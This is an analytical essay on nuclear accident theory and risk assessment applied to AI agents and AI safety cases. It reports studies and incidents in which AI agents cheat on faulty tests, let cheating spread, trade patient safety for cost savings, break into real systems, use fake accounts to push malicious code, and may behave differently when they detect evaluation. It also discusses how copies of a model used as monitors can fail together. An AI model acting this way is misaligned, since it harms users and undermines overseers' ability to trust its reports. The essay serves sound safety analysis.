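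He argues that accidents are then inevitable, partly because failures can combine in so many ways. A system of 1,000 parts has about 500,000 possible pairs of failures and 166 million possible sets of three. Engineers cannot examine them all, so operators will eventually meet a combination that nobody has studied. In a loosely coupled system they can stop and work out what is happening, but in a tightly coupled one the damage is done before they can.

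Management cannot easily solve this. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work explains that unpredictable interactions require operators who can act quickly on their own judgement, whereas tight coupling requires central control, because what one operator does immediately affects the others. An organisation that meets one of these needs will tend to fail the other. Perrow also argues that extra safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. His publisher cites Chernobyl, where a test of a safety system led to the disaster. Perrow concluded that society should give up technologies that combine unpredictable interactions, tight coupling and the potential for catastrophe, including nuclear power.

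The earlier incident at Davis-Besse is a problem for this theory. The stuck valve and the misleading water level had already occurred together there, and an engineer had written a memo about them, so the combination was foreseeable by March 1979. The closed emergency valves were new, but the commission found that they had no significant effect on the outcome, apart from distracting the operators. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that the causes were ordinary failures of management. Even Perrow acknowledges that people at all levels of the company did not seem to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. If so, Three Mile Island cannot show that accidents happen even when people try hard to prevent them.

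### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They observed work on US Navy aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

A carrier's crew lands jets about a minute apart on a moving deck, and many of the sailors are very young. Rochlin and his colleagues noticed that several people watched each landing and that even a junior sailor could call it off. In quiet periods orders came down through the ranks, but when the deck was busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This is a practical answer to Perrow's dilemma, since the same organisation can switch between centralised and decentralised control. Crews trained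 constantly, and officers praised people who reported their own mistakes. The researchers also valued spare capacity and, according to John Downer's *When Failure is an Option* (2009), were scathing about management models that cut redundancy for efficiency.

If the nuclear industry had worked this way in 1977, Kelly's memo might have reached the control room of every reactor of the same type. After Three Mile Island, American reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to pass on such warnings.

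But the Berkeley group chose organisations because they had good records, so it could not tell whether badly run ones had the same habits. Aircraft carrier crews also practise their most dangerous task many times a day, while a reactor crew may never face a serious emergency outside a simulator. And the systems were not all tightly coupled. An air traffic controller can gain time by telling an aircraft to circle, but a reactor crew has no way to pause decay heat.

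The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the high-reliability school, but he found many near misses. As Downer notes, false indications from safety devices and backup systems in the missile-warning network had nearly triggered nuclear wars. Sagan later described how backups can make a system less safe: a single event may disable them all, people may neglect a job because they assume a colleague will do it, and managers who feel protected may take bigger risks. A backup can also cause an accident. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that the designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

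Downer gives an imaginary example in which adding backups makes a system less safe, even though the backups fail independently. An aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of losing the aircraft, through an explosion or the failure of every engine, is about 2.8 per cent with two engines and 3.9 per cent with four. The extra engines almost eliminate the danger of losing all power, but they double the number of engines that can explode.

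An accident-free decade does little to settle the argument between Perrow and the Berkeley group. It may reflect good management, but Perrow also expects disasters to be rare. An accident does little to settle it either, because admirers of high-reliability organisations can say that the organisation involved was never highly reliable. A better test would compare plants of the same design under different managers. If their rates of serious near misses differ widely and stay different, management matters a lot. Investigators could also separate near misses that repeat known faults, which a better organisation could have prevented, from combinations nobody had seen before, which Perrow says no organisation can eliminate. American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1990s than in 1980, which is good evidence that organisations can reduce common failures but much weaker evidence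 about rare combinations.

### Teams of AI agents

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for 'Normal AI Accidents'* (2018). He argued that even AI systems with narrow uses often belong to opaque, tightly coupled networks in competitive settings, so their errors can spread before anyone detects or contains them. He concluded that large cascading failures were inevitable and that policy should prepare for them. He was writing before language models could carry out long tasks by themselves. Companies now run these models as agents that use software tools and act with little supervision, often in teams that pass work to each other.

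Such teams are complex in Perrow's sense, but their operators can partly choose how tightly coupled they are. A model has nothing like the decay heat that a reactor keeps producing after shutdown, so an operator can pause a team of agents, inspect the files and restart from a saved copy, provided the agents have not already acted on the outside world. Commercial pressure discourages such pauses, because speed is a large part of why people use agents.

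Two experiments published in November 2026 examined how these teams fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. Every member of a team ran on the same model, and the researchers repeated the work with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharging a patient cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents had to choose between safety and savings, because meeting both targets was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95 per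 cent, would alone bring average spending to $1,080 per patient.

Teams usually chose savings more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from a test of the same team on a different task.

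The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to somebody else. To test this, they had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap in the sepsis task but only 16 per cent in the news task, which was not statistically significant. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so even the larger figure is a correlation.

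The attempted remedies are more informative because the researchers did control those. On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's code did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety, which resembles practice on aircraft carriers, did not work either. Appointing one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager, and it brought teams on all five models up to the single-agent standard. This supports the high-reliability school's belief that organisation matters, but in these teams authority had to belong to a named agent.

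*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads among AI agents. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem. One of the tests for the code contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code merely to satisfy the test, and to report a task they could not complete. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with four per cent of those that saw only honest work.

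Catching a cheat only partly stopped later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that examined the submissions approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the file did not say whether the cheat had passed, and 82 per cent did if the file marked the cheat as accepted.

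Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was planted to cheat. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with two per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after those three rounds was only 12 per cent.

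These numbers do not describe AI agents in general. Fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. On a second problem in the large networks, no agent cheated. Still, the way cheating spread fits Perrow's theory well. A faulty test, an automatic label and a shared file were each fairly harmless alone, but together they turned one violation into many. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, because each agent's work is checked before it can influence the others.

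### Why copies of a model are not separate layers

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several parts that were supposed to fail separately. The two emergency water lines at Three Mile Island were backups for each other, but the same maintenance test had probably left both closed. Downer describes a purer case, the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The guidance computer received a number too large for its software, shut down and handed control to an identical backup, which shut down for the same reason. Several copies of a model checking an agent's work could also fail together, so a company that relies on them might be wrong to assume it has defence in depth.

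Nuclear engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. Suppose that each of n safeguards fails with probability p, and that a fraction β of those failures has a cause that affects them all. The chance that every safeguard fails together is then roughly:

P ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

If three copies of a model each miss one dangerous action in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same action once in a million times. But if a tenth of each copy's misses come from a blind spot that all the copies share, all three will miss about one dangerous action in a thousand (0.1 × 0.01) because of the blind spot. Independent mistakes add less than one in a million to that rate. The risk is therefore about a thousand times higher than it would be if all the mistakes were independent. A fourth copy would barely change it, because extra copies reduce only the risk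 from independent mistakes.

The one-tenth is an assumption, and the real fraction could be much higher for copies with the same weights and instructions. An attacker who finds a prompt that deceives one copy can try it on the others, whereas nobody searches for a vibration that will break every pump. Different instructions can help: Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the cheating agents but still rejected almost every cheat, because its job was to look for them. Using models from different companies should help more, though probably less than the simple calculation implies. Downer cites experiments in which backups of different designs were safer than identical ones but still failed together more often than independent ones would have. AI companies train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, so models from different companies probably share some blind spots.

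### Can engineers make a system reliable if they cannot specify it?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that the field would succeed if it adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, and that some AI safety researchers were making a serious mistake by rejecting them. He later pictured hundreds of pages specifying how a model should behave in each area of use and what error rates would be acceptable. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is a reply to him by a physicist who moved from an engineering firm to AI safety research. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.

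According to the essay, engineers who build something that must work the first time know exactly what it should do and in what conditions. They have a model that predicts its performance from its parts, and they check the predictions against measurements from many tests. A bridge designer can list the loads and winds that a bridge must survive. Nobody could write such a list for an AI that founds and runs a new kind of company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. The author still regards the engineers' rigour as a bare minimum. Some of his former colleagues built an instrument for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere, where they could not test it beforehand. AI would also have to behave well the first time it had the chance to seize power irreversibly. He thinks a specification would have to cover the system's motives rather than its actions, but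 admits he does not know how to write one.

Some replies defend a more modest version of Achiam's position. One commenter would start with narrow tasks, such as making a model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. The author answers that a car can be that reliable on a dry indoor track and still fail at speed in cold rain. Another commenter hopes that a data centre full of mostly well-behaved AIs could keep the few bad ones in check, as institutions do with unreliable people. This would only work if the AIs failed independently, which copies of one model may not do. A third recommends the methods of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which start from the outcomes to prevent and the conditions that make them possible, rather than from a list of everything the system should do.

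Nuclear history gives some support to this last approach. Reactors are far easier to specify than AI, but the specification at Three Mile Island still left out a leak from the top of the pressuriser. Afterwards the industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators no longer had to identify the accident before responding to it. They now check a short list of conditions, such as whether water covers the core and whether heat is leaving it, and act to restore whichever has failed. An AI company could similarly stop any agent that gains access to an outside network or switches off its own monitoring, whatever the reason. But this works only for measurable conditions. After the accident, reactor owners installed instruments that showed whether the core was losing water, but AI developers do not yet have a comparable way to measure a model's motives.

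## Can the chance of a rare catastrophe be known?

Meltdowns are too rare to show how often a new type of reactor will have one, so engineers estimate the chance by combining the rates of smaller, more common failures, such as pumps that do not start and valves that stick. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and nuclear regulators around the world use it. AI companies might hope to use the same method to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, so it matters how reliable the nuclear estimates are.

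### From a flat battery to a meltdown

Suppose a plant loses power from the grid about once in twenty years. Two diesel generators should then start, and either can run the cooling pumps alone, so core damage follows only if both fail. An analyst draws a fault tree for each generator, working backwards from "the generator does not start" to everything that could cause it. If the starter battery is flat on 4 attempts in 1,000, the fuel line is blocked on 3 and a cooling valve is shut on 3, the generator fails on about one attempt in 100. The analyst adds the chances where any one fault is enough and multiplies them where several things have to go wrong together. The chance of core damage in a given year is then:

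0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000005, or one in 200,000

Now suppose that the site also floods about once in 1,000 years, and that the flood cuts the grid connection and drowns both generators. The flood is a common-cause failure, and it gets its own branch:

0.001 + 0.000005 = 0.001005, or about one in 1,000

Core damage is now about 200 times as likely. An analyst who never thought of the flood would still calculate one in 200,000, and could not find the mistake by checking the arithmetic. A real assessment has thousands of branches, and many of them require an estimate of how often operators will do the wrong thing, which is harder to measure than how often batteries go flat.

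### The Rasmussen report

American regulators did not use such calculations at first. They chose the worst accidents they considered credible, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe, and required designers to show that the plant would survive them. This did not establish how likely a worse accident was or how much harm it would cause. A 1957 government study estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people. When an update in the mid-1960s produced much larger figures, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, did not publish it for years. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, draw on the work of the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, to argue that the commission turned to probabilities because public discussion of the consequences threatened the industry's political survival.

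In 1972 the commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a study of the risk. His team drew fault trees for two plants, and the NRC published the result in October 1975. The Rasmussen report put the chance of a core melting at one in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Its summary estimated that, with 100 reactors in operation, an accident that killed at least 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many, at one in a million per year. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

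The NRC later appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group praised the method and recommended wider use of it, but judged the error bands "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had used sparse data and some poor statistics, and could not properly account for failures with a common cause. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

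The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. Licensing had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The accident involved both, so the report looked prescient. But the accident supported the report's ranking of dangers more than its probability estimates. American power reactors had run for a little over 400 reactor-years by then. At the report's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one in that time was about two per cent.

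The NRC returned to the method and adopted safety goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should be no more than a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents, and a similar limit applies to cancer. Since nobody can observe such small risks, the agency settled on a working benchmark for the plant of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. Advisers to the IAEA proposed the same figure for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. *Safe Enough?* (2021), Wellock's history of these efforts, follows the long attempt to find a number that defines how safe is safe enough. The NRC now calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it considers the estimates alongside older requirements such as defence in depth rather than relying on them alone.

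If each of the world's 440 or so reactors only just met the benchmark of a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, one of them would still suffer core damage about every 23 years on average.

### Prediction against record

Five power reactors have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, two and a half times the benchmark. Estimates from soon after Fukushima, when the total was nearer 14,500 reactor-years, were higher; the physicist M. V. Ramana, for example, put the rate at one in 3,000.

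The result depends on how one counts. A single tsunami disabled all three reactors at Fukushima, so for most purposes it is fairer to count them as one accident, which makes three accidents in total, or one per 6,700 reactor-years. But the list leaves out reactors in which only some of the fuel melted, such as Fermi 1 in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980.

If every reactor had exactly met the benchmark, the expected number of accidents so far would be two. Chance alone would then produce three or more about 32 per cent of the time, so three accidents don't prove that the industry has missed the benchmark. They don't prove that it has met it either, because with so few events the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true average runs from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. If the five damaged cores had been independent, the record would look worse, since five or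 more would occur by chance only about five per cent of the time.

The record is much better at ruling out extreme claims. If the average risk had been one accident in a million reactor-years, the chance of three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been roughly one in a million. Manufacturers do claim risks this low for new designs. The French company Areva told a British regulator that its EPR reactor would suffer core damage once in 1.6 million reactor-years. The historical average cannot refute that figure, because the EPR has safeguards that the older plants lacked, but too few EPRs are running to confirm it.

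After Chernobyl and Fukushima, many nuclear experts said that the accidents had little bearing on plants of other designs. The sociologist John Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, the combined thousands of years that plants of other designs have run without an accident are little evidence that a given plant is safe.

### Why airliners are easier to judge than reactors

Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, goes further and argues that nobody can know the reliability of a reactor to the level that regulators require. He begins with the limits of testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which falls to five per cent when pn equals 3. After n trials without a failure, therefore, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that:

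p < 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure show that a system fails less than about once in 100 times. Testing this way is practical for a car door but not for a safety-critical part of an airliner, which has to average a billion hours between failures. Downer notes that a single test unit would have to run for 114,000 years to accumulate a billion hours. Under the 3/n rule, it would have to run three times as long. Supporting Areva's figure in the same way would take 4.8 million accident-free reactor-years, or about 11,000 years if all of the world's reactors were EPRs.

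Engineers get around this by testing parts and multiplying their failure rates, as in the example of the two generators. But the result depends on how well the tests and the assumption of independence represent the world, and no further test can fully settle that. For example, aviation regulators fire dead birds into running engines to see whether the engines survive. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, and specialists still argue about the right species, number and speed. Such doubts hardly matter for most engineering, but they matter a great deal when the claim is one failure in a billion hours, because a very small error in the assumptions can change the result by more than the claimed rate itself.

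Airliners fly so many hours that statisticians can check the predictions afterwards, and for most types the predictions hold up, even though this reasoning implies that nobody should be able to certify an airliner either. Downer's explanation is that regulators really rely on the record of earlier models, not on the multiplication. A new airliner is a slightly altered old one, so the regulator can look up how earlier models performed and ask whether the changes are likely to make things worse. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials into passenger aircraft only after air forces had tried them out for decades. Manufacturers also study every crash. The loss of two Comet airliners in the early 1950s taught them that square windows concentrate stress at the corners, which the pressure tests had missed. Such lessons are narrow and stay useful only while the design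 stays much the same.

He uses Concorde as an example of what happens otherwise. It flew at twice the speed of other airliners, with new wings, alloys and landing gear, and for 24 years it had no fatal crash. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 flights without a fatal crash would show only that the risk was below about one in 17,000 per flight. When one crashed near Paris in 2000, Concorde's record became far worse than that of ordinary airliners.

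Aviation's method can still fail when a design changes slightly. The basic design of the Boeing 737 was half a century old when two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. New software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed their noses down. Service history is good evidence about the parts that have not changed, but someone still has to judge how much difference the new part makes.

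Reactors lack the numbers and stable designs of airliners. The few hundred in operation include several basic types and several generations of each, and builders adapt even nominally identical plants to local earthquake and flood risks. In Downer's view, the NRC therefore has to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. He also expects reactors to be less safe than airliners, because their small numbers and varied designs give designers fewer relevant failures to learn from.

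Some of the failures nobody could predict will come from beliefs that were reasonable at the time. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, calls these "epistemic accidents". A single mistaken belief is enough to cause one, whereas Perrow's normal accidents require a strange combination of events. Fukushima's flood defences worked as designed, but the designers had underestimated the largest possible tsunami, and regulators' models contained the same underestimate. Downer concedes that the example is open to dispute, because better seismology was available by 2011.

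### What the risk analysts reply

Few risk analysts would defend the Rasmussen report's comparison with meteorites today. They usually reply that critics fault PRA for failing at something good regulators don't use it for. George Apostolakis, an engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, argued in a 2004 essay that PRA is valuable because it makes analysts work through thousands of combinations of failures, rank them and state how uncertain the results are. In his view, regulators should then weigh those results along with everything else they know.

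The Rasmussen report, for example, found that at one of the two plants it studied, a pair of valves separated the high-pressure water in the reactor from low-pressure pipes outside the containment building. If both valves failed, the pipes could burst and let radiation bypass the building. The NRC later ordered operators of similar plants to test such valves, a precaution that could be justified without a precise probability.

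Analysts can also learn from near misses, which the NRC has run a programme to examine since Three Mile Island. They treat whatever failed as certain and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. In the example with two generators, a grid failure in which one generator did not start would count as a one-in-100 chance of core damage. By adding up many such events, analysts can estimate the risk without waiting for a disaster.

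These replies are strong, but they do not solve Downer's problem. The near-miss calculation still relies on the fault tree for everything that did not happen, so it leaves out any floods that the tree omits. Omissions can distort rankings as well as totals. If the plant's owner puts a third generator in the same basement, an analysis without the flood shows the risk falling from one in 200,000 to one in 20 million. The true risk stays at about one in 1,000, and moving one generator uphill would be a far better use of the money.

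How much this matters depends on how officials use the estimate. A rough estimate is good enough for deciding which valve to inspect first, but not for deciding that a disaster needs no preparation, which is how Downer and Ramana accuse governments of using it. They write that the NRC treats an accident on the scale of Fukushima as "hypothetical" rather than "credible", and that American evacuation plans suit small leaks better than large ones. This is a little harsh on the method, because Rasmussen's team calculated the consequences of severe accidents as well as their likelihood, and officials used those calculations when they drew the ten-mile evacuation zones around American plants. But Downer and Ramana are right that people are tempted to stop thinking about consequences when the estimated probability is very low, which is also when the estimate is least trustworthy.

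### What an AI safety case would have to show

Policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set capability thresholds, which are test results that trigger extra safeguards. A risk threshold would cap the chance of the catastrophe itself. To meet one, a developer would need a safety case like those that British nuclear operators write, with evidence that outside critics can challenge.

Suppose a government borrowed the nuclear benchmark and set the limit for a catastrophic loss of control at one in 10,000 per year. By the 3/n rule, showing this from experience alone would take 30,000 uneventful years, so the developer would have to estimate the risk from its parts, as a nuclear analyst does. If a model tried something seriously harmful once a year, and two independent monitors each missed such an attempt at most once in 100 times, the developer would just meet the limit. Three hundred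 staged attempts without a miss would support the figure for each monitor. An AI company can run that many tests in an afternoon, which makes AI easier to study than a reactor in this respect. However, the estimate rests on questionable assumptions, including that the model makes only one attempt a year and that the monitors fail independently.

One number a fault tree needs is the rate of attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. After finding a fourth, it scanned a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million.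 The second rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first, mostly because the larger set includes many transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to break into a real system. Neither rate could be used in a fault tree for the next model, which may have different abilities and do different work.

The same incidents show how hard it is to make a complete list of hazards. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the models had real access. A single partner built the tests in all four cases, so they all came from one mistake. The first search also missed the transcripts containing the fourth case. A careful analyst might have listed "the test environment is not sealed" as a hazard beforehand, and probably will from now on. Nuclear engineers also learned about the hazard of flooded generators after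 the event.

The third assumption is that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Better training may explain it, or the models may have realised that they were being evaluated. If they did realise, a thousand clean tests could be very weak evidence of how they behave outside testing, and running more would not help.

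People use frontier models billions of times, which gives these models more service experience than any airliner. AI companies can learn from common, visible failures, such as wrong or rude answers, as aviation does. But they replace their models within months, and the new models can do things the old ones could not, so an old model's record is weak evidence about the dangers that matter most. In that respect, to use Downer's comparison, each new frontier model is closer to Concorde than to the latest version of an old airliner.

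### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest thing AI has to a safety case challenged by outsiders is a series of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports. The first concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that this risk was low.

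In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model scored too well on the available tests for them to show its limits, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim.

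The longest argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The argument is structured roughly like a fault tree. Anthropic says that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to the company, is "very unlikely", and that if it existed, the company's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means five per cent and the safeguards would fail 40 per cent of the time, the chance of a catastrophe is two per cent, far above anything a nuclear regulator would accept. Reading "very unlikely" as one in 10,000 would give a reassuring answer, and there is no count of past failures to show which reading is right.

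Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, exercises in which researchers deliberately designed bad training, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. These should not be multiplied together as if they were independent, because a model good at hiding its aims might defeat more than one. A separate claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the analysis has not missed any important path to catastrophe. Anthropic lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

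Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but largely for a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were reliable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

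A small research reactor may be safe because it produces too little heat to melt its fuel, whatever its operators do. That is an excellent safety case, but it doesn't show that the power station its owners want to build next would be safe. Likewise, an argument from a model's limited capability no longer holds when a more capable model arrives, which in AI takes months. The safety case would then have to rest on safeguards, and on METR's reading these were not yet strong enough to support it.

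The review was limited to the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or black out any part, though it did neither. METR can only publish its opinion, and lacks a British nuclear regulator's power to demand further evidence and refuse permission until satisfied.

METR had much better access for its work on research automation, but outside readers did not. METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's accompanying study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much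 of that evidence was open to several interpretations, so an outside scientist cannot check whether METR interpreted it well.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. She thinks companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control. She would rather have investigators gather evidence on specific questions and publish as much of it as possible. Nuclear history supports her case for publishing evidence. Lewis's group could find the faults in the Rasmussen report because Rasmussen's team had published its trees and failure rates along with its final estimates.

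### A reliability engineer's assessment

In December 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*. The essay gives the views of its author, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, rather than the institute's. Refineries sort their hazards on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. The author estimates that the largest risk a well-run refinery routinely accepts from any one source is about a one-in-10,000 chance per year of killing one person. NASA accepts a one-in-270 chance of losing the crew on a mission, but the crew know the odds and have agreed to them.

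The author takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome of AI and puts its likelihood at five to ten per cent, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. No refinery's risk matrix includes that combination of severity and likelihood. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would stop work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded three in a million. Five per cent is more than 10,000 times higher than that limit.

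This comparison is weaker than it looks because it treats a survey of opinions as a failure rate. The experts were also estimating the danger from a whole technology over an unstated number of years, not from one project in one year. The author admits both points and replies that even an estimate a thousand times smaller would be alarming. That is true, but it does not make the estimate better founded. The essay's guess that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of ten or a hundred has the same weakness.

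The essay is more useful on the difference between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. The closed emergency valves at Three Mile Island were a hidden failure. AI companies have them too. Anthropic disclosed that a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Reliability engineers look for hidden failures by testing standby equipment on a schedule. The author fears that AI training can create them. A company that catches a model deceiving its testers may be tempted to train it until it passes the test. The result might be an honest model or one that has become better at deceiving, and the test can no longer show which.

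The author also asks AI companies to do what mature industries do, which is to tell decision-makers how large a risk would be if nobody acted, what they propose to do, and how much risk would remain. This request does not depend on any view about extinction. As far as the author knew, no major AI company had published a concrete estimate of the remaining risk. Anthropic's "low" is a step in this direction, but readers cannot compare it with a numerical limit or easily tell how much the risk has changed between reports.

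A limit also needs a consequence for failing to meet it. An American utility that cannot satisfy the NRC may not run its reactor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out charges against Anthropic, including that its revised safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

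## Why do regulators and operators leave known dangers in place?

A limit on risk protects people only if someone acts when the evidence suggests that a plant has exceeded it. Before several of the worst events in nuclear history, people with the authority to act knew about the danger and left it in place. Few of them were reckless, but their institutions gave them reasons to wait. American, Soviet and Japanese records show how those reasons influenced their decisions.

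### The agency that promoted reactors and policed them

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the American nuclear programme. In 1954 it gave the commission a dual mandate to encourage a civil nuclear industry and to keep that industry safe.

The duties came into conflict in September 1972, when Stephen Hanauer, a senior safety adviser at the commission, proposed that it stop approving pressure-suppression containment. In this design, escaping steam passes through a pool of water or over ice and condenses before much pressure builds up, so the building can be smaller and cheaper. Hanauer thought the savings were not worth the risk, partly because hydrogen from damaged fuel would be more concentrated in a smaller building. Joseph Hendrie, a senior licensing official, replied that a ban was attractive in some ways, but that reversing the policy "could well be the end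 of nuclear power". He said it would cast doubt on plants already running and block others under review. The commission went on licensing the design.

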